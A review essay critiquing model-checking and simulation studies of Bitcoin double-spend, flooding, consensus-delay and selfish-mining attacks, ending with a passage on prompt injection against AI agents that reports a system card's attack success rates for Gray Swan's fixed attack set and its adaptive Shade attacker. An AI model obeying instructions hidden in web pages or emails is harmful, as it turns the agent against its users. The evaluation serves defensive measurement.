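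Bitcoin's pseudonymous designer, Satoshi Nakamoto, used an approximation in the original 2008 paper, which assumed that honest miners always take exactly the average time to find z blocks. If an attacker has 10% of the hash rate and a merchant waits for five confirmations, the approximation puts the attacker's chance of success at 0.09%, about half the exact value of 0.18%. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017) corrected the analysis in *Double spend races* and expressed the exact probability through a standard function, the regularized incomplete beta function. Because Nakamoto's approximation understates the risk, merchants need more confirmations than his figures suggested.

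For an attacker with 10% of the hash rate, starting early raises the probability of a successful double spend after six confirmations roughly 300-fold, from 0.0002% to 0.059%. The choice of scenario therefore matters more here than any statistical refinement.

Rosenfeld's exact value lies inside only 36 of the 58 legible intervals that Chaudhary and colleagues report, a total of 22 misses where about three would be normal. In 21 of those misses, the whole interval lies below the exact value, so the simulation underestimated the attack's chance of success. The two sets of results do rise and fall together, and Chaudhary and colleagues describe them as comparable.

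| Attacker's share | Depth | Rosenfeld's value | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.400 | 0.26 to 0.36 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.207 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.600 | 0.46 to 0.56 |
| 35% | 3 | 0.470 | 0.46 to 0.56 |
| 35% | 6 | 0.297 | 0.33 to 0.43 |
| 40% | 3 | 0.635 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 40% | 6 | 0.493 | 0.34 to 0.44 |

The most obvious possible explanation is a difference in success conditions. The UPPAAL description mentions no head start, and without one, an attacker with 30% of the hash rate overtakes at depth one with probability 0.31. This is below the reported interval of 0.46 to 0.56, while Rosenfeld's 0.60 is above it. The description also requires the main chain to be longer than the confirmation depth, which means waiting for one more block. If the attacker keeps the head start, this condition gives 0.43, which is still below the interval. However, it fits the scenario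 as a whole better, with 42 of 58 intervals containing the value it gives.

However, a stricter condition cannot explain every miss. With 35% of the hash rate and a depth of six, the reported interval lies above Rosenfeld's value, and a stricter condition would only widen that gap. The estimates also change unevenly. At depth three, raising the attacker's share from 35% to 40% should raise the probability from 0.47 to 0.63, but the reported interval hardly changes. At depth two, going from 25% to 30% moves the interval from 0.09–0.19 to 0.31–0.41, nearly twice the rise that the formula predicts. A different rule for winning would shift the estimates smoothly, so this unevenness suggests that something else varied from one row to the next, perhaps the rates entered for the pools. The models are online, so somebody could rerun them to check.

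More runs would only have narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

### Two-phase proof of work

Chaudhary and colleagues also modelled two-phase proof of work, a defence against large pools that Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer proposed in 2014. After solving the usual puzzle, a miner has to solve a second one that requires the private key controlling the payout. Pool operators would not want to give that key to strangers, so they would have to solve the second puzzle on hardware they trust. A pool that relies on outside miners would lose much of its advantage.

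Sampling is more useful here because the formula (q/p)^z no longer applies. The time to find a block is now the sum of two exponential waits, so a pool that has finished the first puzzle is closer to a block than one that hasn't, and the race is no longer a series of identical coin tosses.

In the simulations, an attacker with 50% of the power for the first puzzle but only 5% for the second succeeded at depth one with probability 0.07 to 0.17, compared with 0.9 to 1 under ordinary proof of work. An attacker with 10% for the first puzzle and 45% for the second succeeded with probability 0.19 to 0.29, up from 0.08 to 0.18 under ordinary proof of work. The scheme moves power from large pools to whoever owns the most trusted hardware, so Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that it fails if large pools also own plenty of that hardware.

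Bastiaan (2015), in *Preventing the 51%-attack*, had used continuous-time Markov chains and reached a more favourable conclusion, that the scheme works as promised. The survey *Stochastic Modeling Approaches for Analyzing Blockchain* (2020) reports that Bastiaan checked the model by simulation in PRISM.

### A race with a hidden limit

An earlier UPPAAL model, in the 2015 paper by Chaudhary, Fehnker and colleagues, stored the whole tree of blocks. It had four pools, and the malicious one held exactly half the hash rate. An attacker with that share always catches up eventually, but the estimated probabilities were well below 1 and fell as the depth increased.

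The model allowed at most 200 blocks, which can account for the shortfall, because an attacker with half the hash rate can take much longer than that to draw level. The last column below gives the exact probability that such an attacker draws level within 200 blocks.

| Depth | Reported interval | Runs | Exact, within 200 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 to 0.97 | 118 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 0.86 to 0.95 | 140 | 0.888 |
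| 3 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 211 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 277 | 0.778 |

All four exact values fall inside the intervals. The sampling therefore seems to have worked well, but it estimated a different quantity from the intended one. The query allowed 500,000 steps, so a reader who looked only at the query would not suspect that the race could end after 200 blocks.

### Twenty percent and a few days

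In *Twenty Percent and a Few Days*, Fehnker and Chaudhary (2018) studied an attacker who keeps trying. Supporters of a rival version of Bitcoin had suggested mining a long branch in secret and publishing it all at once, to undermine confidence in the existing version. In the model, the attacker abandons unpromising branches and starts again until the secret branch has at least six blocks and is longer than the public one.

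The average time to a successful attack can be calculated exactly if the attacker gives up whenever the public branch gets ahead. With 20% of the hash rate, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.003793 and lasts 1.644 blocks on average, counting both sides' blocks, so success takes an average of 1.644/0.003793 ≈ 433 blocks. At twelve minutes per block, the average in 2017, that is about 5,200 minutes. UPPAAL's estimate was 5,403 minutes, 4% higher. For an attacker with 10% of the hash rate, the exact answer is about 167,000 minutes and UPPAAL's estimate was 134,023, a fifth too low. The time to success has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so even an estimate from 100 runs would typically be off by about 10%, which is too imprecise to report to the minute.

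Fehnker and Chaudhary tried 12,597 rules for when the attacker should give up, and found a better one that lets the attacker continue from slightly behind. For an attacker with 20% of the mining power, it cuts the average time to succeed to 3,582 minutes, or two and a half days. The figure in the paper's title comes from this result.

According to the University of Twente's *Bitcoin more vulnerable to attack than expected*, a group with 20% of the computing power could force all other users to accept a new standard within a few days. The model supports the narrower claim that such a group could replace about six blocks. It leaves out other miners' behaviour, so it can't show whether they would then adopt the group's rules.

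The finding that an attacker can succeed without a majority was not new either. Rosenfeld had written in 2012 that double-spending is possible with any share of the hash rate. According to *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025), Farokhnia and Goharshady made the point again in 2024 for attacks that reverse blocks. The 2018 simulations added an estimate of how long a persistent attacker would need.

### When calculation does better than sampling

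The one-phase races above did not require sampling. Their outcome depends only on how far the attacker is behind the public chain, so a program can store the probability of each distance and update it after each block. Following a race for 200 blocks takes tens of thousands of small steps, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. The result has no sampling error, so a probability of two in a million is as reliable as one of a half. The transactions and wallets in the UPPAAL models made the state much larger without affecting who won.

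Sampling becomes more attractive when a model includes the delay in sending blocks, which can leave miners with different versions of the chain. To study this, Bistarelli, De Nicola and colleagues (2023) extended PRISM with blocks and ledgers in *Stochastic modeling and analysis of the bitcoin protocol*. All the miners in their model are honest, and forks arise only from delay. The model has infinitely many possible runs, so the team sampled 100,000 for each estimate, at 99% confidence.

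To check the model, they confirmed that a block appears within ten minutes about 63% of the time, as expected from the exponential distribution. *A Probabilistic Choreography Language for PRISM* (2025) later generated a second version of the model from a higher-level description and obtained similar probabilities for finding a block. Agreement between the two versions is some evidence against coding mistakes, which confidence intervals don't reveal.

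The most extreme probabilities that Bistarelli and colleagues report go beyond what their sampling can support. They put the probability of a five-block fork at about 10⁻⁸, and the probability that most miners agree after six confirmations at 1 − 10⁻¹². An event with probability 10⁻⁸ would occur about once in 100 million runs. If an event never occurs in 100,000 runs, the 99% interval for its probability still extends to about 5 in 100,000.

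A formula can give probabilities this small. *A Formal Analysis of the Bitcoin Protocol* (Laneve and Veschetti, 2020) derives one for the growth of forks in a similar model, and it also gives a probability of about 10⁻⁸ for a fork of five blocks. Laneve and Veschetti could evaluate the formula for 10,000 miners, while each simulation with 17 miners took around 48 hours.

Laneve and Veschetti also give a formula for an upper bound on the chance that a hostile miner catches up from m blocks behind, but it is too low. For a pool with 14.1% of the hash rate, they put the bound at 8^(−m), while the simple race, with no delays, gives (0.141/0.859)^m, or about 6.1^(−m). At m = 6, their bound is only about a fifth of the simple race's value. The error arises because their sum counts each tally of blocks once, although the same tally can arise in several orders. For example, an attacker who gains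 a block by finding three while the honest miners find two can do so in two orders. A simulation of a few thousand runs at m = 1, where success is common, would be enough to tell 1/8 from 1/6.1.

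## Do the published results on consensus-delay attacks hold up?

A double-spender has to win a mining race only if the seller waits for confirmations. When sellers hand over the goods as soon as a valid payment appears, a buyer can cheat more easily by paying two of them with the same coins before the first payment reaches the blockchain. In *Statistical Model Checking of Common Attack Scenarios on Blockchain*, Fedotov and Khritankov (2021) estimated how often this works and concluded that a network could make the risk negligible by forcing each user to wait 650 seconds between payments. Their simulations don't support that conclusion, mainly because of the input data.

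### Three models in SBIP

Fedotov and Khritankov built their models in SBIP 2.0, a statistical model checker that represents a system as interacting components. Each component is a stochastic timed automaton, whose waiting times can be random. *Performance Evaluation of Stochastic Real-Time Systems with the SBIP Framework* (Nouri and Mediouni, 2017) explains how the tool produces a run. The tool draws a random waiting time for every event that could happen next. The event with the shortest wait happens, and the tool draws new waits for the events it affects.

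The modeller can supply any distribution for a wait. If the modeller gives only an earliest and a latest time, SBIP draws uniformly between them. If the modeller gives only an earliest time, SBIP adds an exponentially distributed delay to it. Every choice therefore has a probability, but some of these probabilities are defaults that nobody has measured.

One of the three models concerns the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into network addresses. New users' software finds its first contacts through DNS, so an attacker who plants a false address can divert their payments to a fake network. The attacker sends many queries and forged replies at once, hoping that a reply has the same transaction number as a query. There are 65,535 possible numbers, so with n queries the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − 1/65,535)^(n(n−1)/2), which passes one half at 302 queries. Fedotov and Khritankov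 put this formula into the model and got a similar curve back, which checks the simulation but is not evidence about DNS. They also report that cryptographic protection of DNS records stops the attack if the hash is longer than 20 bits. Their own bound on the attacker's chance is 65,535 times the number of queries, divided by 2 to the power of the hash length. For a thousand queries and 20 bits that comes to 62, which is useless as a bound because a probability cannot exceed 1. The hash functions they list have at least 160 bits, and the attack is hopeless against those.

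The other two models share the same scenario. The adversary pays user A, waits at least t′, and then pays user B with the same coins. Each user checks the signature, compares the payment with the confirmed blockchain, and releases the goods immediately if both checks pass. The attack succeeds if the adversary gets both goods. The property allows 10¹² time units for this, so the deadline doesn't affect the result in practice. The outcome of a run depends on whether the first payment gets into the blockchain before B checks the second.

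The two models differ in what delays the first payment. Unconfirmed payments wait in a memory pool, or mempool, on each node of the network. In mempool flooding, an attacker fills these pools with junk payments so that genuine ones wait longer. In a consensus-delay attack, the delay comes later, while a finished block spreads to the majority of nodes. For each simulated attack, Fedotov and Khritankov drew a delay at random from Bitcoin records for 2016 to 2021, using mining times for the flooding model and block propagation times for the consensus-delay model.

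For the flooding model, the researchers tried gaps in steps of 50 seconds up to 500, then in steps of 10 seconds up to 650. The attack succeeded with probability around 0.8 for gaps up to 500 seconds. The probability was below 0.5 after 570 seconds and stayed at about 0.1 after 610. For consensus delay, they give a graph but no figures in the text. They describe the decline in probability as smoother and attribute this to the greater spread of the propagation data. They recommend the 650-second gap against both attacks, along with fixed transaction fees and a fixed time limit for payments in the mempool.

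Karame, Androulaki and Capkun had proposed other defences in 2012. A seller could listen to the network for a while before delivering, or run extra "observer" nodes that pass on every payment they receive. Fedotov and Khritankov object that an attacker can send the second payment just before the first is accepted, after the listening period has ended, and that observers add traffic.

### What an estimate of 0.1 can show

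Fedotov and Khritankov set both the precision and the error probability to 0.1, so an estimate of 0.1 is compatible with any true value from 0 to 0.2. The usual standard for Bitcoin payments is that a risk below 0.1% is negligible, and an estimate this coarse cannot show that the attack has stopped working by that standard.

They attribute the floor of 0.1 to the precision setting, but that setting doesn't set a minimum for the estimate. The algorithm they cite, by Hérault and colleagues, would have returned 0 if no simulated attack had succeeded. The estimate stays near 0.1 from one gap to the next, which suggests that about one in ten simulated attacks succeeded.

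The paper doesn't report the number of runs, and how firmly the simulations establish this depends on it. Budde and colleagues list SBIP as using the Okamoto bound, which gives 150 runs at these settings. Hérault and colleagues' original algorithm uses 4 ln(2/δ)/ε² runs, or 1,199, eight times as many for the same guarantee. With 150 runs, an estimate of 0.1 means 15 successes, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 0.06 to 0.16. With 1,199 runs, it would be about 0.08 to 0.12. Under either formula, the simulated risk at long gaps is too high to call negligible.

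Even if the attack had failed in all 150 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success probability would still have been 2%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a successful attack.

Fedotov and Khritankov chose 0.1 because smaller values made the evaluation slower without changing the result much. They worked on a dual-core processor with a limit of 90 minutes. Finer settings are feasible in SBIP, at least for some models. *Performance Evaluation of Complex Systems Using the SBIP Framework* describes a study of an aircraft network with both parameters at 0.01, for which the Okamoto bound requires 26,492 runs per estimate. The abstract of *SBIP 2.0* also mentions support for rare-event methods. But Fedotov and Khritankov are probably right that more runs would have changed their curve little, because its shape comes from the input data.

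### Averages in place of block times

The reference list titles the mining data "Average time to mine a block in minutes". An average over many blocks is a poor substitute for the time a particular payment has to wait, because single block times vary widely and averaging removes most of that variation.

As a simplification, we can assume that block times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 600 seconds and that the first payment gets into the next block. The attack then succeeds if that block takes longer than the gap, t′. The probability of this is e^(−t′/600). The table compares this probability with the reported results, and with the probability if each simulated wait is an average over a day (144 blocks) or a week (1,008 blocks).

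| Gap, seconds | Reported success | Single block times | Daily averages | Weekly averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 570 | below 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 610 | about 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 650 | about 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.005 |

The attacker's reported probability of success falls by about 0.7 between 500 and 610 seconds. It would fall by 0.07 if calculated from single block times, by 0.57 from daily averages and by 0.70 from weekly averages. The reported curve is also roughly flat from 0 to 500 seconds, whereas with single block times the probability would fall by more than half over that period. The sudden drop near ten minutes therefore looks like a result of averaging.

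This is an inference from the dataset's title and the shape of the curve. Fedotov and Khritankov don't make the comparison or state what period each entry covers. Anyone could test the inference by loading single block times into their published model.

They argue that the position of the drop confirms the model, because the average wait in the mempool is around 600 seconds and the first payment has most probably left it after that time. But blocks do not arrive at regular intervals, and under the exponential model 34% of single block times exceed 650 seconds. The gap would have to be about 23 minutes to reduce the attacker's chance to 10%, and 69 minutes to reduce it to 0.1%. A seller who waited 69 minutes could have had about six confirmations by then.

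The estimated probability of 0.8 at short gaps is harder to explain. With no gap, the second payment should almost always arrive before the first is confirmed. Fedotov and Khritankov again attribute the result to the precision of the estimates, but sampling error would scatter them around the true value. An estimate of 0.8 with a precision of 0.1 is also evidence against a true value of 1.

Their other reason is that t′ is only a lower limit, so the simulated attacker may send the second payment later. SBIP's default would then add an exponential delay, whose average length the paper doesn't give. A real attacker has no reason to wait, so this delay makes the attack look weaker than it is. It doesn't explain the flat stretch either. A delay long enough to make a fifth of the attacks fail at a gap of zero would make far more of them fail at 500 seconds, when the first payment is much closer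 to confirmation, so something else in the model must cause the flat stretch.

The mining data illustrate the difference between sampling error and model error. If single block times are exponential, the true attack success probability at a gap of 650 seconds is 0.34. The reported estimate is about 0.1, which is off by 0.24 despite a stated precision of 0.1. Tightening the precision to 0.001 would take about 1.5 million runs and leave the estimate just as far from 0.34, because more runs reduce sampling error but don't correct a wrong input distribution.

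### Delays that the attacker causes

Even the 34% figure assumes that nobody is interfering with the first payment, although somebody is in both attacks. The simulated adversary in the flooding model sends two payments but does not flood the network. The model does not represent the number of junk payments, their fees or the space they take up in blocks. The historical delays reflect flooding only to the extent that somebody was flooding Bitcoin at the time.

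In a simple extension of the model, the flood keeps the first payment out of the next block but not the one after, so the payment has to wait for two blocks. The chance that two blocks take longer than t′ is e^(−x)(1 + x), where x = t′/600. At 650 seconds this is 71%. If the flood delays the payment by two blocks instead of one, the chance rises to 90%, and the recommended gap would stop only one attack in ten. How many blocks of delay an attacker can afford depends on fees, which the model omits.

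An attacker can also choose the timing. Drawing a delay at random from five years of records amounts to assuming that the attack comes at a random moment, but a sensible double-spender waits until the mempool is already full.

The consensus-delay model has the same weakness. Fedotov and Khritankov take the attack from *Tampering with the delivery of blocks and transactions in Bitcoin* (Gervais, Ritzdorf and colleagues, 2015), where the adversary interferes with delivery. The simulation instead uses propagation times recorded in normal operation, when nodes mostly relayed blocks quickly. Those times don't show how long an attacker can keep a block from the second seller, which is what matters here. If an attacker can do so for 20 minutes, a gap of 650 seconds gives no protection during that time, however quickly the rest of the network receives the block.

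The description of this model also doesn't mention the time needed to mine a block. A node simply puts a payment into a block and starts spreading it. If the model itself omits that wait, it leaves out about ten minutes on average. Fedotov and Khritankov's advice of 650 seconds comes from the flooding experiment anyway, not from this model.

The gap is also hard to enforce. To reject the payment to B for coming too soon, B or the network has to know about the payment to A. But anyone who knows about that payment can already see that the second one spends the same coins, and can reject it without measuring the gap. Where news of the first payment hasn't arrived, which is the situation a consensus-delay attacker tries to create, nobody can tell that the gap was too short.

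### Replacing the data

Fedotov and Khritankov acknowledge much of this. They state that the double-spending models concern networks with fast payments, and that the results are incorrect if the models' assumptions fail. They published the models and invite users to add connection delays, network layout or tools for tracking floods. They also suggest adapting the models to private blockchains, whose operators may have better records than the public has for Bitcoin. They concede that a forced gap between payments makes sense only where the first payment matters more than prompt handling of the second.

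The only explicit test they give for data is whether the records have gaps or many null values, and a complete series of averages passes it. They also argue that the model needs no change to account for effects such as network layout and flooding, because historical data can include them implicitly. That argument holds for conditions that were common when the data were collected, but it fails for an attack designed to create conditions that were rare.

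*Performance Evaluation of the NDN Data Plane Using Statistical Model Checking* (2019) used better inputs with the same tool and the same settings of 0.1 and 0.1. It examines a forwarder, a program that passes packets through an experimental type of network. The researchers modified the real forwarder to log the delay of individual packets. In each experiment they discarded the first 67 million samples as warm-up and kept the next 16.8 million. They repeated this for different numbers of processing threads, packet name lengths, sending rates and placements in the computer's memory, then fitted separate distributions for the factors that made a difference.

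Their measurements were also flawed, because logging takes time and made every delay look longer. They acknowledge this and rely more on the trends than on the exact values. In the model, with one processing thread and fast traffic, a short queue oddly lost fewer packets than a long one. They checked the real program and found that the forwarder's queues had no rule giving replies priority over new requests, so a long queue filled up with requests while the replies were dropped.

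For the double-spending models, the equivalent would be recording how long individual payments wait on a test network while somebody floods the mempool or withholds blocks at a known rate. The gap could then be judged against the delays that an attacker of a given strength can cause. 150 runs per setting would then be enough to reject a bad rule, because an attack that succeeds 71% of the time shows up within the first few runs.

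## What happens when the attacker chooses the strategy?

The attackers in these simulations followed scripts the researchers had fixed in advance. A real attacker can look at the state of the race and pick the best option at that moment.

A simulator needs a script for the attacker because it can draw only events that have probabilities. Block times have stable frequencies that analysts can measure, but an attacker's decisions don't, because they depend on what the attacker wants and knows. They also depend on the defence, so records of past attacks come from attackers who faced a different one.

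Simulating the attacker's choices at random can underestimate how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker gets ten two-way choices right in a row. An attacker who knows the sequence always succeeds, but simulation with uniformly random choices would give a success probability of 1 in 1,024.

### All adversaries, or one selfish miner

In 2015 Juan Garay, Aggelos Kiayias and Nikos Leonardos proved security properties of the Bitcoin Backbone Protocol, a simplified description of Bitcoin that divides time into rounds. One, chain quality, means that honest miners found at least a stated share of the blocks in any long enough stretch of the chain. Another, common prefix, means that honest miners agree on the chain once they ignore its last k blocks. The proof covers every strategy available to an adversary who can withhold blocks and reorder the messages that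 each miner receives. However, its bound on the probability of failure contains unspecified constants, so it can't be used to calculate that probability for a particular attacker and k.

*Model Checking Bitcoin and other Proof-of-Work Consensus Protocols* (DiGiacomo-Castillo, Liang and colleagues, 2020) uses UPPAAL to get such numbers. Because the tool doesn't handle nondeterminism, the paper models one adversary, a selfish miner, instead of all possible adversaries. A selfish miner keeps new blocks secret and releases them when doing so makes honest miners' work worthless.

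Simulations compared Bitcoin's first-come rule for tied branches with uniform tie-breaking, in which a miner picks a branch at random. The attacker had 33% of the mining power, and honest miners found a block in about 2% of rounds. Random tie-breaking made chain-quality failures rarer, because the attacker could no longer win nearly every tie by delivering blocks quickly. But it made common-prefix failures more frequent, because forks took longer to resolve when honest miners were split about evenly between two branches.

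The stated precision was ±0.05 at 95% confidence. A single comparison shows little when the two failure rates differ by less than that, as happens for long stretches of chain, where both rates approach zero. The chain-quality result is still fairly convincing because the same rate was higher at every length tested.

The common-prefix result depends more on the choice of attacker. In the model, the adversary sets the order in which each honest miner receives blocks, and the selfish miner uses this power to win ties. An adversary who wanted long forks could instead show one branch first to half the miners and the other first to the rest, which would produce much the same split under Bitcoin's existing rule. DiGiacomo-Castillo and colleagues doubt that anybody could divide a real network so evenly, because blocks spread from node to node by gossip. If they are right, the model gives its attacker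 too much control over delivery. Either way, the simulation compares the two rules against only one attacker, and their ranking could change against another.

### Computing the best strategy

The standard remedy is to leave the choices in the model and calculate the attacker's best option in each state. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of available actions in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each action. A strategy σ specifies which action to take. Once σ is fixed, no free choices remain, so the process becomes an ordinary Markov chain and the attack has a definite success probability, P^σ. The worst case for the defender is

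P_max = the maximum of P^σ over all strategies σ.

*Automated Selfish Mining Analysis for DAG-Based PoW Consensus Protocols* (2025) puts this in one line: "the optimal policy is the worst-case attack."

Value iteration finds the maximum without trying every strategy. It starts by giving each goal state the value 1 and every other state 0. An action's value is the average value of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Each round replaces the value of every non-goal state with that of its best action. After i rounds, a state's value is the highest probability of reaching the goal within i steps. The values rise towards P_max, and the best action in each state gives the strategy.

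A similar calculation can minimise the time an attack takes. Take Fehnker and Chaudhary's persistent attacker, whose secret branch must reach six blocks and overtake the public one. Whenever the public branch grows, the attacker can continue or start again from the newest public block. Fehnker and Chaudhary had looked for a good rule by simulating thousands. *An Overview of Modest Models and Tools for Real Stochastic Timed Systems* (2022) describes how a model checker later found the optimal strategy in a few seconds. The attacker should start again in three situations:

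- The public branch grows while the secret one is still empty.
- The secret branch has one block and the public branch gains its third.
- The secret branch has two or more blocks and falls three behind.

For an attacker with 20% of the hash rate, this strategy takes 311.4 blocks on average, counting both sides' blocks. The next table gives the average number of further blocks for each option in a few positions.

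| Secret blocks | Public blocks | Continue | Start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 311.0 | 311.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 311.8 | 311.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 310.8 | 311.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 312.0 | 311.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 237.8 | 311.4 |

Some of these decisions are very close. In the first row, continuing saves 0.4 blocks out of 311. The time to success varies so much between runs that separate simulations of the two options would need several million runs each to show which is better.

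At twelve minutes per block, the optimal average is about 3,740 minutes. Fehnker and Chaudhary estimated 3,582 minutes for their best rule, which is lower than any rule can average if the two models match. An error of this size, about 4%, is normal for their sampling. Choosing the lowest of thousands of noisy estimates also favours rules that had lucky runs.

### The best attack on Bitcoin

For Bitcoin, mathematicians have gone further and settled what the strongest attacker can do when messages take time to arrive. Gaži, Kiayias and Russell (2020), in *Tight Consistency Bounds for Bitcoin*, proved that the protocol is secure against every attacker if

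r_a < 1/(Δ + 1/r_h),

where r_a and r_h are the average numbers of blocks that the attacker and the honest miners find per second, and Δ is the longest possible message delay. Honest miners need 1/r_h seconds on average to find a block, and delay can cost them up to Δ seconds more before everyone builds on it. The attacker has to be slower than that.

The threshold is 49.8% of the total hash rate with one block every 600 seconds and a delay of at most 10 seconds. It is 48.1% with one block every 13 seconds and a delay of up to 2 seconds, as on the smaller network Ethereum Classic. The chance of failure falls exponentially with the waiting time if the attacker's share is below the threshold, but an attacker above it can prevent consensus just by mining a private chain.

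A merchant needs to know the probability that an attack succeeds after a particular number of confirmations, and the private chain is not the attack that maximizes it. Cao and Guo (2025), in *How to Beat Nakamoto in the Race*, found the strongest attack by modelling the attacker as a Markov decision process. A real attacker can act at any instant, which would make the process unmanageable, so they also let the attacker decide where each block goes at the moment somebody finds it. This attacker has decisions to make only when blocks arrive. Cao and Guo proved that the best strategy never uses this extra power, so it is also the best for an attacker who lacks it.

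In the "bait-and-switch" strategy, the attacker delays honest blocks for as long as possible and mines a secret branch. When that branch is as long as the chain that everybody can see, but a newer honest block is still on its way, the attacker publishes the branch. Honest miners who haven't yet received the newer block may then extend the attacker's branch.

Once the attacker's strategy is fixed, the process is a Markov chain, and multiplying k matrices with k + 1 rows each gives the exact probability that the attack succeeds against k confirmations. A computer does this almost instantly for 25 confirmations. Cao and Guo's graphs show probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰, which are far too small to estimate by ordinary sampling.

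"Best" here means best on average. *Everything is a Race and Nakamoto Always Wins* (2020) proves that no attack is best for every possible sequence of block times, because the right move can depend on blocks that nobody has found yet. The result also depends on the model's assumptions, such as constant hash rates and a delay that never exceeds Δ. But within those assumptions it covers strategies that nobody has thought of, which simulations of a scripted attacker can't do, however many are run.

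### Too many states to calculate

These exact methods need a compact description of the state. *Tailstorm* (2023) notes that the state space can become prohibitively large for more complex protocols, and that many researchers have therefore tested hard-coded attacks. It instead trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. On Bitcoin, the learned attacks came close to the known optimum.

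That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how close a learned attack comes to the optimum on a protocol whose optimum is unknown. Chatterjee, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues make this objection to earlier learned attacks in *Fully Automated Selfish Mining Analysis in Efficient Proof Systems Blockchains* (2024). They studied selfish mining on chains that replace proof of work with resources such as disk space or a stake in the currency. Producing a block on these chains takes little computing, so an attacker can try to extend many old blocks at once. They limited how many old blocks the attacker can extend, which keeps the number of states finite. Their procedure then gives a strategy whose share of the blocks is within any chosen ε of the best possible in the model. In their experiments, this strategy did better than both honest mining and a direct adaptation of Bitcoin's selfish-mining attack.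 An attacker who extends more old blocks than the model allows might do better still.

Lightweight strategy sampling keeps the simulator and draws strategies at random. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each strategy is a 32-bit number. When a run reaches a state with several options, the simulator hashes the strategy's number together with a description of the state and uses the result to pick an option. The same strategy always gives the same choice in the same state, so the simulator doesn't need to store a table of choices, even for a model with billions of states. The hash can also leave out part of the state, so that the simulated attacker doesn't act on information that a real one couldn't see.

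The tester estimates the success probability of each sampled strategy and keeps the highest estimate. This gives a lower bound on the worst case, P_max, because an attacker could use any of the sampled strategies. The sample may have missed a better strategy, so the method gives no upper bound. D'Argenio and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation. To rule out a better strategy, the tester would have to know how likely the sampling is to find an optimal one, and working that out is about as hard as solving the original problem.

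The chance of missing a good strategy can be large. A model with 33 two-way choices has more strategies than there are 32-bit numbers. If an attack depends on making the right two-way choice in each of 20 particular states, only about one random strategy in a million will get them all right.

Even the lower bound can be too high if the tester takes it from the best result among many strategies. Suppose a thousand strategies each succeed 10% of the time and the tester runs each one 150 times. The highest observed success rate will be about 18%. For the intervals to hold for all thousand strategies at once, the tester has to divide the error probability δ among them. With the Okamoto bound at ε = δ = 0.05, each strategy then needs 2,120 runs instead of 738.

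The 2025 version also handles several goals at once. An attacker may want both a high chance of success and a low cost, but there may be no strategy that is best at both. The method estimates the set of best trade-offs, again with a guarantee on one side only. In the paper's tests, it produced useful results on models too large for Storm, an exact tool.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Value iteration assumes that the probabilities of the next states are known. If they aren't, the tester can estimate them by trying actions and recording what follows. The usual method is a loop that samples the system, computes confidence intervals for these probabilities, works out upper and lower bounds on the attacker's best result, and repeats if the bounds are too far apart.

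Kueffner and colleagues found that most implementations of this loop reuse the whole allowed error probability on every pass. They list six earlier works whose correctness proofs fail for this reason. With common types of interval, a tester who can keep sampling indefinitely is certain to eventually get an interval that excludes the true value. One earlier method avoided the flaw by giving each pass a smaller share of the error probability, but it needed many more samples.

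The method uses confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the tester checks the results. It also updates the bounds as samples arrive, without rebuilding the whole model each time, and concentrates sampling on the states that matter most. On average, the tool needed about 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. This matters because such testing is often done on real equipment or slow simulators, where each sample can take a lot of time or money.

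These guarantees require the tester to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Without that knowledge, no finite number of samples can rule out an unseen transition. Kueffner and colleagues use the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability that heads eventually comes up is 1 if the chance of heads on each toss is above zero, however small, and 0 if that chance is exactly zero, and a million tails in a row would be compatible with either case.

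One way round this is to assume that every possible transition has at least a certain probability. If that minimum is 0.001 and a transition doesn't appear in 2,995 samples of an action, the tester can rule it out with 95% confidence. The tester has to repeat this for every action in every state. The other way is to set a deadline. If unseen transitions have a total probability of at most η at each step, they can change the probability of an event within 50 steps by at most 50η. Without a deadline, an attacker who can return to the same state indefinitely will eventually trigger even the rarest transition.

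### A fixed set of attacks on an AI agent

An attacker of an AI agent has far more options than a miner, and nobody knows the transition probabilities. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker has practically endless options because each action is a piece of text.

Anthropic's *System Card* for the model Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports results for two kinds of attacker. The first uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks, covering 37 scenarios, that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions. Against Fable 5.1, this attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, the figures were 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5%. Among other companies' models, the success rate with fifteen attempts was 9.2% for the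 most robust and between 24% and 53% for most.

The second kind of attacker is Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by search and reinforcement learning. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against newer models. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The results are for models with extended thinking and without the extra safeguards that detect injected instructions.

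| Model | Earlier Shade: attempts | Earlier Shade: scenarios | Stronger Shade: attempts | Stronger Shade: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

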